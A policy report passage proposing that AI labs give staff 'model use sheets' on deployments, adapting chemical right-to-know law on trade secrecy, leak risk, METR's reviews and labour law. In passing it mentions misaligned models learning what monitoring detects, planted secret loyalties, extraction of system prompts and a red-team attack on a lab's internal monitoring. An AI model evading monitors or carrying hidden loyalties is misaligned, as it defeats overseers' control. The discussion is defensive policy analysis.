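Acetone's flammability category comes from measurements that any competent laboratory can repeat, but there is no equivalent measurement for the misuse of a model. The chemical criteria also took decades to agree. A United Nations committee began work on the transport of dangerous goods in 1956, and the UN finalised its common system for classifying chemicals only in 2002, according to OSHA. AI labs could not wait that long to start informing their staff.

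A lab that both wrote and applied its own criteria could define its most profitable uses as harmless, though letting each lab write its own would be quick. Chemical manufacturers classify their own products, but they apply published criteria that they did not write. Narayanan and Kapoor see a related problem in red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer that discovers a way to misuse its model may be unable to prevent it, and would then be knowingly releasing a dangerous product, so it is better off not looking. They recommend that outside groups lead this work, but warn that those groups' funders can have agendas too.

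Outside bodies have begun to judge how AI models are used. OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classed the talks between Google and the Pentagon as an "AI Hazard" eleven days before the signing. Its stated reason is that the planned use could plausibly lead to harm, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons without human control. An outsider with only press reports could therefore apply a test based on use before a contract existed. But staff can't use this test to decide which uses deserve most attention, because almost any work for an army, a hospital or a bank could plausibly lead to harm.

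*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the software company Red Hat, proposes giving each AI safety hazard an identifying number, as security researchers already do for software flaws, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem. The numbers are meant mainly for flaws that a developer has fixed, so they would probably not cover a contract that permits surveillance, which is working as its signatories intended.

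It would be easier to begin with facts than with grades of danger. Every deployment would go on the list, as nearly every container gets a label in New Jersey, and certain facts would trigger a full sheet:

- The client is a military, police or intelligence body.
- The refusal rules are looser than the public model's.
- The lab cannot monitor the use.
- The model acts without a person checking first.
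- Only a handful of people in the company have access.

Staff could check most of these triggers without agreeing on how dangerous the use was. The triggers would catch some harmless cases, such as a hospital model that discusses drug doses more freely than the public one, but the only result would be an unnecessary sheet. They would also miss dangers that nobody thought to list. The chemical standard has a category for hazards that are backed by evidence but fall outside its criteria, and a lab's rules should have one too. It would be better if a regulator or standards body, rather than the labs, wrote the list and consulted staff among others.

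### Would anyone read the sheets?

Chemical workers often find data sheets hard to understand and seldom consult them. AI lab staff would cope better with technical language, but they are busy, and their industry has a weak record on documentation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that more than half the entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have incomplete documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model descriptions, calls for comprehensive and user-friendly documentation. Those aims tend to conflict, which is one reason to put the short version in the marker and keep the table for people who follow the link.

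Only a few staff would need to follow the sheets closely, since they could alert their colleagues to anything important. Most of the people who responded to Turner's post about the Pentagon talks had presumably not gone looking for the news. Following the sheets would be easier if the lab sent round a weekly list of new and changed entries. Staff at an AI lab could also have a model search the sheets for them, though they might not want to rely on one whose instructions the company controls.

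Readers' privacy would matter more than it does with chemicals. A painter can open a binder of data sheets without leaving a record, but a company website normally logs who viewed each page. Unless the rules keep those logs from managers, staff could avoid reading the sheets on the most contentious uses.

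## How would a lab's claims of secrecy be tested?

On the sheet for Heron, the lab holds back the agency's name, the full instructions and how the agency's filters work. If the lab alone decides what to hold back, it can hide anything awkward. Chemical law has dealt with this problem for forty years, and most of its methods would work for AI with some changes. The AI versions, like the model use sheet, are suggestions.

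### What a lab might want to hide

The Institute for Law & AI explains that under current American law, a trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. The chemical standard uses the older *Restatement* definition, which excludes information about single events, such as the terms of a secret bid. The price of one contract would therefore probably fail the chemical test but might pass the current one, so the drafters of a law for AI labs would have to choose its definition carefully.

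| What the lab withholds | Is it a trade secret? | Could staff learn the danger without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Almost certainly, unless the lab releases them | Yes, from test results |
| Training methods | Usually | Mostly, if they know what the training was meant to achieve |
| Customers' identities | Often, though some customers announce the deal themselves | Partly, from the type of customer |
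| Contract terms | Prices perhaps; limits on use more doubtful | Not if the limits on use are hidden |
| Model instructions | Sometimes | Only from an accurate summary |
| Security details | Sometimes, but safety is the better reason to hide them | Mostly, from the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Classified work | Usually beside the point, because government secrecy law applies | Often not |

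Model weights are an easy case for secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. People can also learn that a model gives good advice on making nerve gas without having a copy of its weights.

Training methods are nearly as easy, except that the training data might be the best evidence that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to them. The lab could keep its methods secret from most staff but still have to disclose the purpose of each round of training and let a reviewer see the data.

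Secrecy claims are harder to judge for model instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their public models should behave, and users sometimes coax a chatbot into reciting its system prompt. After *Auchter*, the chemical standard does not protect an identity that competitors can readily discover by analysing the product, and the same reasoning would exclude a prompt that users can extract. A lab has a better claim to secrecy when outsiders can't question the model because it is used only internally, although staff may have more reason to read those instructions. It would help to separate wording that competitors would like to have, such as a prompt the lab spent months refining to make a model write good code, from wording that matters mainly to staff. A line telling the model to obey the policy chief would be worth very little to a competitor, but staff would want to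 see it.

Disclosing security details about an AI model carries a risk that chemical disclosure does not, because the model itself might read them. Charnock and colleagues point out that information about safeguards could help misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, as well as human attackers. A model working on the company's network might learn from its model use sheet which behaviour the monitoring is designed to detect, so the lab should keep such details off any page its models can open. It could still tell staff how well the monitoring works. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A sheet could report that result without describing the weaknesses.

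Companies keep some uses secret because disclosure would embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove this risk entirely, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Keeping an unpopular use secret can have economic value, because customers or staff might leave if they found out. The law should explicitly exclude that kind of value. A lab should have to show that a competitor or an attacker would gain from the information, and the possibility that its own engineers would object should not count.

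### Adapting the chemical rules

A chemical company that withholds an ingredient's name must still disclose the ingredient's hazards. Similarly, a lab that withheld a customer's name would still have to state who could be hurt, how, and what protects them. It would also give the type of customer, as on Heron's sheet.

The sheet could describe the scale of a use in fixed bands, each ten times as large as the one before. Suppose the agency runs Heron on the messages of 40,000 people. A foreign government might learn something about the agency's methods from the exact number, so the sheet could show 10,000–100,000. The top band should not be open-ended, because "over 10,000" would cover both a single investigation and the surveillance of a whole country. The number of people who *use* a model should be handled differently, because a very small number may be alarming. A powerful model available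 to three executives is more worrying than one available to three thousand engineers. Chemical companies must give exact figures for hazardous traces below the lowest band, and labs could similarly be required to give the exact number of users when there are fewer than ten.

Every omission should be marked, and AI evaluators already have a good way to do this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted further information that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether the missing information mattered, which they couldn't learn from a blacked-out line alone. A model use sheet could give the reason for each omission (commercial, security, privacy or classification) and record whether an independent reader had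 seen the missing part and thought it important.

The chemical procedure for written requests needs to be shorter for AI labs. The engineer who taught Heron when to refuse might ask for the exact triggers so that she could test whether the extra training had weakened other refusals. A chemical company has thirty days to refuse a request, but a lab could answer in ten working days because it wrote the instructions itself. If the lab refused, it would have to explain in writing what an attacker could do with the triggers and offer her an alternative. She would probably accept being able to run her tests on the model without reading the text.

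A contracts manager might want the agency's name because he has heard that one of the possible agencies spied on journalists. Only health needs count under the chemical standard, and his need is a moral one. It is reasonable, but nearly everyone at the lab could claim it, so it cannot be enough to justify disclosing the name. Instead, a reviewer who knows the name could tell him whether a court has found in the past five years that the client unlawfully spied on journalists. The reviewer would have to limit the number of such answers, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one client among 1,024.

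A lab could give an on-call safety engineer the power that right-to-know laws give a clinician, to declare an emergency and demand a secret at once. An engineer who decided that a deployment was about to cause serious harm would immediately get the instructions, the logs and a contact at the customer, and would justify the decision in writing afterwards. Some alarms would be false. Each of these would waste a few hours and show a secret to one more employee, which seems acceptable.

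The lab should bear the burden of proof, as chemical companies do. It would have to show that the information was not already known, that a competitor or attacker would benefit from it, and that the sheet described the danger adequately without it. Deadlines matter as much as the burden of proof, because a dispute over a chemical's name can last most of a year, and a lab could start and finish a troubling project in that time. A claim should lapse if the lab files no evidence within ten days, and a reviewer should have to decide any other claim within about a month.

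### Matters a lab could never withhold

New Jersey has a list of substances that nobody may keep secret. A similar list for AI would save staff from arguing over the most serious cases one at a time.

The strongest candidate is any instruction or training that makes a model favour particular people, a danger *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. The case against including it is that nearly every commercial model favours somebody. A shop's AI assistant recommends the shop's goods, and a model that manages an executive's diary is supposed to put that executive first. A rule that covered all of this would make the dangerous entries hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. It could instead cover instructions to favour named people over the law, over the company's published rules, or over users who have not been told.

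Nobody who plants a secret loyalty will write it on a list, but the rule would still help anyone who discovered the instruction. They would not have to argue about whether it was a trade secret, because hiding it would already be an offence.

| Other candidates | Case against | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to hide information | Many products keep their prompts confidential, and some safety tests depend on deception | Instructions to hide things from the lab's safety staff, its board or a regulator |
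| Weakened safeguards | Attackers would learn which deployment to go after, and labs need unrestricted models for testing | The fact of the change and who approved it, without the method |
| Monitoring of the lab's own staff | It could warn a thief or a harasser under investigation | The general practice, leaving out individual cases |
| Serious harm that has already happened | Publicity before a fix helps people copy it | Disclosure within two weeks |
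| Military, police and intelligence customers | They might move to a supplier with fewer scruples | The type of customer and the limits on use, except where the law forbids it |

The objection about military customers deserves some weight. If one careful lab tells its staff about such work and loses the contract, the work will go ahead elsewhere, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The objection is much weaker against a law that binds every lab in the country, though a government could still build its own system or use an open model.

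### How likely is a leak?

Labs will reply that thousands of employees cannot keep a secret. OSHA made a similar argument in *Auchter*, and a simple calculation gives it some support. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of everyone else. The chance that none of *n* people leaks in a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

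| People with access | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.1% is assumed, not measured, but the pattern holds for any small figure. To bring the yearly risk for 2,000 people down to 2%, each person would have to be one-hundredth as likely to leak, which no confidentiality agreement is likely to achieve.

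A lab should therefore write the all-staff sheet on the assumption that a journalist will eventually read it. This limits what the sheet can contain, but most of Heron's sheet would be acceptable. Leaking the phrase "a domestic intelligence agency" would bring brief bad publicity, whereas leaking the agency's targets could get someone killed, and a lab can't get stolen weights back. The second tier, perhaps twenty people, would see customers' names, full instructions and complete contracts. Very few people, if any, need to be able to copy the weights.

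The calculation also shows that the leak objection is weak when many people already know the secret. If 300 people know it, the yearly risk of a leak is about 26%, and adding twenty reviewers raises it to 27%. A lab that claims it cannot risk telling reviewers should first have to state how many people already know.

Leaks are correlated, though, because anger spreads and a single contract can upset hundreds of people in the same week. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year, during a dispute, each person has a 1% chance of leaking. Each person's average chance of leaking is still 0.1% a year. For 2,000 people, the chance of a leak in a randomly chosen year falls from 86% to about 10%, but in the year of the dispute a leak is practically certain. For twenty people, the chance in a randomly chosen year stays at just under 2%, and in the year of the dispute it is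 18%.Limiting a secret to a small group therefore helps most with the secrets that make people angriest.

Independence also fails when everyone's copy is stored in the same place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' software. An intruder with that access doesn't need a disloyal employee, and restricting a file to twenty readers gives little protection if it is on the same system as everything else. The tiers need separate storage as well as separate lists of names.

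Finally, people may become less careful as the group grows, because a leak is harder to trace to any one of them. The 0.1% might be too high for a group of 20 and too low for a group of 2,000, which would make the difference in risk between the two groups even larger.

### METR as a test case

Somebody has to read the withheld material and decide whether the lab is right to withhold it. Anthropic has at least let outsiders do the reading. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access".

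METR had already been reading Anthropic's private documents for a year. It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's later risk reports argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

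*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) is a good example of outsiders reading withheld material on the company's terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, without the wider access the company has since promised, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore assess Anthropic's argument but not check it against the company's records.

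Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but a right to know requires a reviewer whose findings the company cannot suppress.

METR got better terms for its next project, which measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but the public did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This time METR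 had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

This work exposed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the company was. In its *Review of the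 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR was testing Anthropic's claims about risk and had no power to test its claims of secrecy. It could report that a redaction mattered but could not order Anthropic to lift it. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

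### Who should review the claims?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close ties to the company, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has been open about much of this, disclosing that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This openness makes its findings easier to trust, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

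Cotra (2026) objects more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the study of whether AI could escape human control is too new to have settled methods for measuring the risk, and that standards can't develop if the public has to rely on experts' private judgement. This is a strong argument against leaving forecasts of catastrophe to confidential reviewers. It matters less for most disputes about how a model is used, because any honest reader can tell whether a contract contains the words "should not" or whether a customer is a police force.

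Secrets can also leak from an outside evaluator. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached anything sensitive, but it counted both as near misses.

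Unlike METR, a regulator could demand documents, overrule a redaction and fine a lab that refused to comply. Canadian officials have read chemical companies' secrets for decades, and companies have come to accept it. But the government is also one of the labs' most important customers, so a federal official might be reluctant to rule that the Pentagon's contract terms should appear on a sheet for all staff. Officials may also lack the expertise to judge whether a page of model instructions would help a competitor.

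Elected staff representatives would understand the instructions and know which omissions their colleagues cared about. Showing them a secret would reveal it to only a few more people, all already bound by confidentiality agreements. But they depend on the employer for their pay and careers, and often own a lot of its shares. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators rule out anyone with equity in the company, which would presumably exclude most of its employees. A representative who found something damaging shortly before a sale of shares would be under a lot of pressure to keep quiet.

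Because the three have different weaknesses, they could usefully divide the work. Elected staff would choose which omissions to challenge, an evaluator would read the withheld material and report whether the sheet was accurate without it, and a regulator would decide the cases in which the lab still refused to disclose it. Most claims would never need to reach the regulator.

### Immunity for telling officials

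An employee who already knows a secret, and thinks the lab is hiding something unlawful, has separate but limited legal protection for disclosing it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added this immunity at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). Under GovInfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, the official text, nobody can be held criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or, "directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal, and an employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can use the secret in that lawsuit on similar terms.

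A worker who obtains a chemical's name under OSHA's rule and decides to give it to OSHA must tell the company beforehand or at the same time. The 2016 immunity has no such condition, so an employee can go to an official without alerting the lab. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that covers confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue that employee but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

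A court first applied the immunity in 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the company counterclaimed that she had kept its trade secrets and passed them to her lawyer. She had handed over the material under a court order, and the court held that the immunity covered it. She won on that point, but she had to defend herself in court first, and that prospect would deter many people.

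The immunity would not protect someone who told a colleague, a journalist or METR, since none of these is an official or a lawyer. It covers only liability under trade secret law, so an employee might still face a claim for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law, which leaves a serious gap where a use is dangerous but legal.

A right to know would narrow that gap. If the law required a lab to list every deployment, leaving one off would be a violation, and an employee who suspected an omission could show the secret instructions to an official in confidence. California's SB 53 already has a little of this effect, because a large lab that misdescribes how it manages catastrophic risk may be breaking the law. Each new duty to disclose lets employees report another kind of suspected violation under the immunity, without any change to the wording of the 2016 Act.

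### Why classified work is different

Nearly all of these devices fail for classified work because they depend on the secret belonging to the company. A chemical manufacturer can be ordered to share its formula with a worker who signs a confidentiality agreement, but no such agreement makes it lawful for a lab to show classified details to an uncleared employee, and doing so can be a serious crime.

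Suppose Heron's contract were classified. The type of customer might be secret too, so a fixed list of categories would not help. Marking the omission could reveal that a secret project existed. The lab would not have to prove competitive harm, because it could cite the government's decision to classify the contract. In an emergency, the safety engineer on call could not read the logs without clearance, and the logs might be on a government network that the lab cannot reach. The 2016 immunity would not be a defence, because it covers only trade secret law. METR could review the claim only if the government cleared its staff.

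President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. It lets people with authorised access challenge a classification decision, but an engineer without clearance cannot know whether there is anything to challenge.

Staff could still learn some things about classified work. The Pentagon publicly announced its 2025 contracts with four labs, and many of the choices a lab makes before it delivers a model need not be classified. Unless the government had classified these facts too, the lab could tell staff that it accepts classified work, that it has agreed to loosen certain refusals, and that it will not be able to monitor the results. It could also make sure that some of the representatives elected by staff held clearances. Those representatives could then read the contract and take a concern to an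 inspector general or a congressional committee entitled to hear it, but they could not tell their colleagues what they had read.

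## Who could create and enforce the right, and what if leaders hide a use?

Nothing yet requires a lab to write a model use sheet. OSHA could try to issue a rule, a state could pass a law, a lab could promise to write the sheets, or a union could bargain for them. No source appears to compare these routes for AI labs, so the comparison here is this report's own, based on chemical law, labour law and the AI bills in Congress.

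### OSHA and danger to outsiders

OSHA wrote the chemical standard and already has inspectors, but its authority probably stops at workers' own safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets it set standards for safe jobs and workplaces. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule that made large employers require Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests. The majority held that the Act covers hazards of work, not public health in general, and that a danger people face everywhere does not become occupational because they also face it at work. The Court accepted that OSHA could protect workers whose jobs carry a special risk, such as researchers who handle the virus.

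A model that picks targets for a foreign war fails this test. A model that escaped its developer's control might harm the lab's staff, but probably no more than it would harm their neighbours. OSHA could perhaps regulate software that sets a punishing pace of work, or a model that runs equipment in a biology laboratory. Sheets on those hazards would not cover Heron, the hypothetical model that ranks intercepted messages for an intelligence agency.

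Congress could widen the Act, but the job would go to OSHA, which has little expertise in AI. Asking OSHA for a narrow rule is also risky because, under *Gade*, a federal standard on AI hazards to workers could displace stronger state rules on the same issue.

### State law and federal preemption

State legislatures have more freedom, and California and New York already regulate the largest labs. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws. The Senate defeated an attempt to pass one in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Technology companies and the White House's AI chief then failed to add one to a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

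President Trump turned to executive action instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also reports that the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

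EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the president cannot displace state laws, and it is right that an executive order cannot repeal one. An agency can displace a state law if Congress has given it the authority, as OSHA did with its chemical standard, but EPIC argues that the commission has no such authority. Even without that authority, pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its Act with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

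The leading bill in Congress is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI as targets.

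The bill's first area covers what a developer discloses "to any State, member of the public, or other person". An employee is presumably an "other person", so the bill could block a state law requiring labs to give model use sheets to staff. But it would block such a law only where the information relates to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines about as narrowly as California's SB 53 does. A line telling staff that the customer is a police force, or that the lab has loosened a refusal rule, might not relate to catastrophic risk under that definition.

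A state law that based the right on preventing catastrophe would therefore be easier to strike down than one based on employees' interest in knowing what they are helping to do. The bill also exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state could require every large employer to tell staff what their work is for. But every other industry would then have a reason to oppose the law.

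The bill will die when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. A right to know for staff ought to count as stricter, though Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill must also survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

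Neither sweeping preemption nor a federal right to know therefore looks likely soon. A state that passed its own law in 2027 would probably be sued but would have a fair chance of winning. Waiting for Congress is also risky, because it could preempt state laws without protecting whistleblowers. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 combined three years of preemption with whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions only the preemption.

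### A promise from the company

A lab could start writing sheets next month without waiting for any legislature, but it could also stop writing them. When Google dropped its 2018 principles on weapons, its staff had no way to hold the company to them.

American courts sometimes treat a company policy as part of the employment contract, but this gives staff limited protection. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits employees have already earned. A promise written into an engineer's own contract would be harder to withdraw. But if the lab broke it, a court would ask how much money she had lost, and she would usually have lost none.

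A lab that wanted to bind itself could put the promise in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Developers must follow their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The lab could still amend the framework to withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### How unions asked for chemical names

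Unions had a legal route to chemical names before OSHA issued its standard. The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer must also give the union the information it needs to bargain or to check that the company is following its contract. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) hears complaints.

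In 1977, prompted by the case of the sterile pesticide workers, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union wrote a form letter for its local branches to send to companies. *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, a 1984–85 law review article, reports that 110 branches sent it. The letter asked for the chemical name of every substance the plant used or made, statistics on illness and death, results of health studies, and a list of the contaminants the company monitored. More than half of the companies supplied at least some of this information. The union filed charges against two that refused, Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing (3M) and Colgate-Palmolive. Another union brought a similar case against Borden Chemical.

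At 3M's plant in Minnesota, workers regularly handled drums marked only with code numbers. One 3M label warned that breathing a substance could cause "temporary headaches", but the supplier had warned that it could be fatal. Colgate dismissed the letter as a "fishing expedition". Borden was worried about a paint that coloured Coors beer cans and had one secret ingredient.

All three companies claimed trade secrecy and said, in different ways, that the list would not help the union. The D.C. Circuit's *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983) records that 3M also told its union to rely on the company to keep workers safe.

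The NLRB decided the cases together in April 1982. It held that health and safety are conditions of employment, and that a union can hardly bargain over them if it does not know what its members are breathing. The companies had to hand over every chemical name that was not a trade secret, which at 3M was nearly the whole list.

The board ordered the companies to bargain with their unions over the conditions for seeing the few chemical names that were trade secrets. A union might agree, for example, that only its toxicologist would read the list. The board reasoned that each company and its union had dealt with each other for years and were better placed than officials to design safeguards. The board itself would weigh secrecy against health only if the two sides failed to agree.

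One board member, Howard Jenkins, dissented in part. He thought that once the names were relevant, the company had to disclose them, and the two sides should bargain only over how. *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* explains that this would have shifted the burden of proof to the company. Under the majority's order, a union whose talks failed would have to return to the board and show that the company had rejected adequate safeguards. Under Jenkins's approach, the company would have to show that the union had refused to cooperate, and delay would count against the company.

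The companies and the unions both went to court. In June 1983 the D.C. Circuit upheld the board's orders in full. Judge Harry Edwards called it "patently fallacious" to say that a union must trust an employer's good intentions on safety. A union did not have to point to a particular accident or illness, and if it asked for too much, the company still had to answer the rest of the request.

But the court would not give the unions an unconditional right to the secret names. It relied on *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), in which the Supreme Court had refused to make a company give a union its aptitude tests without better safeguards. A company would probably be breaking the law if it still refused when the two sides could find conditions that protected the secret, but if no such conditions existed, the board might have to accept the refusal.

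More than five and a half years after their first letter, the unions had won only an order to bargain over the secret names. The board had not required the companies to prove that the names were trade secrets. *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* argues that this favoured employers, and the criticism seems fair. Bargaining can produce sensible safeguards when both sides want an agreement, but if a company would rather keep its secret, every month of talks helps it. OSHA's rule, published five months after the judgment, at least made companies meet set conditions for withholding a name. It could also protect the more than three quarters of American workers who had no union.

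### Would a lab have to bargain over how its models are used?

The union's right to information depends on what the employer must bargain about. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that a union can insist on bargaining only over wages, hours and conditions of employment. It may raise other subjects, but the employer can decline to discuss them, and the union may not strike to make the employer bargain over them. Employers must bargain over safety at work, but generally not over decisions about the basic direction of the business.

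In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business, even though workers lost their jobs. A company must bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. If a union cannot insist on discussing a closure, it can hardly insist on discussing whether to sell Heron to an intelligence agency. Few decisions are closer to what Justice Potter Stewart had called "the core of entrepreneurial control" than the choice of customers.

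A lab would probably still have to bargain if it used a model to monitor its engineers, grade their work or discipline them. It might also have to bargain over the effects of replacing some of them with a model.

A union could also learn about the other uses indirectly, by asking for a clause that let staff decline work on weapons or surveillance without penalty. Work assignments are much closer to an ordinary condition of employment than the choice of customers is. Staff would need to know what each project was for to use the clause, and the union could request that information to check that the lab was honouring it. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning about the safety clauses in the chemical contracts. Nobody seems to have tried this at an AI lab, and the duty to bargain does not oblige a lab to agree to the clause.

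The larger obstacle is that hardly any lab staff have a union that can bargain for them. No union appears to have won recognition for research staff at a leading lab. The Alphabet Workers Union has had members at Google since 2021, but it does not bargain with Google for the company's own engineers. A union bid began at Google DeepMind's London office in May 2026. If it succeeded, the union would gain a right under British law to information for bargaining, but employers may withhold anything they received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. Google could probably use both exceptions to withhold information about its Pentagon contract.

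American labour law also excludes supervisors and managers, which could leave out many senior researchers. The NLRB has become less independent too. According to a June 2026 post on the blog that published Gantt's article, the Supreme Court had ended removal protections for agencies. A president whose government buys a lab's models can therefore dismiss the officials who would hear a complaint from the lab's staff.

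| Route | Could it cover danger to outsiders? | Who would enforce it? | How could it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA rule | Probably not, unless Congress widens the Act | OSHA's inspectors | A new rule or a court decision |
| State law | Yes | State officials, and staff if the law lets them sue | Repeal or federal preemption |
| Company promise | Yes | Usually nobody outside the company | The company changes its mind |
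| Union contract | Only if the lab agrees | The union, usually through arbitration | The contract expires |

A state law looks like the best of these options because it can cover outsiders and the lab cannot withdraw it. In the meantime, a company promise would be a useful trial, since legislators could see what the sheets cost and whether anything leaked.

### When a request goes unanswered

Suppose the engineer who taught Heron when to refuse asks to see its new instructions, and the lab ignores her. Her options depend on how the right was created.

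Under a law like New Jersey's, the engineer could complain to a state official or sue the lab herself. A worker whose employer ignores the federal chemical standard can complain to OSHA but cannot sue under the federal Act. A union would have six months to file a charge with the NLRB, though a later refusal can give it more time. When Borden argued that its union had filed too late, the D.C. Circuit answered that the union had asked again that November and been refused again. If the lab dismissed the engineer for complaining, she might sue for wrongful termination, but Gantt points out that this helps only after she has lost her job.

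An employee might also stop work. The New Jersey Revised Statutes allow this on full pay until the employer answers, but federal law gives employees much less protection.

The leading federal case is *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). In 1974 a maintenance worker at an appliance factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later two colleagues refused an order to work on the screen. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

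The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the OSHA regulation that the men relied on. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a task could kill or seriously injure them, who have no time to get help from OSHA, and who have, where possible, asked the employer to remove the danger. The employer may not punish them, but the Court noted that the regulation does not require the employer to pay them for work they refuse to do. The regulation does not help the engineer, because Heron does not threaten her life and an unanswered request is not an emergency.

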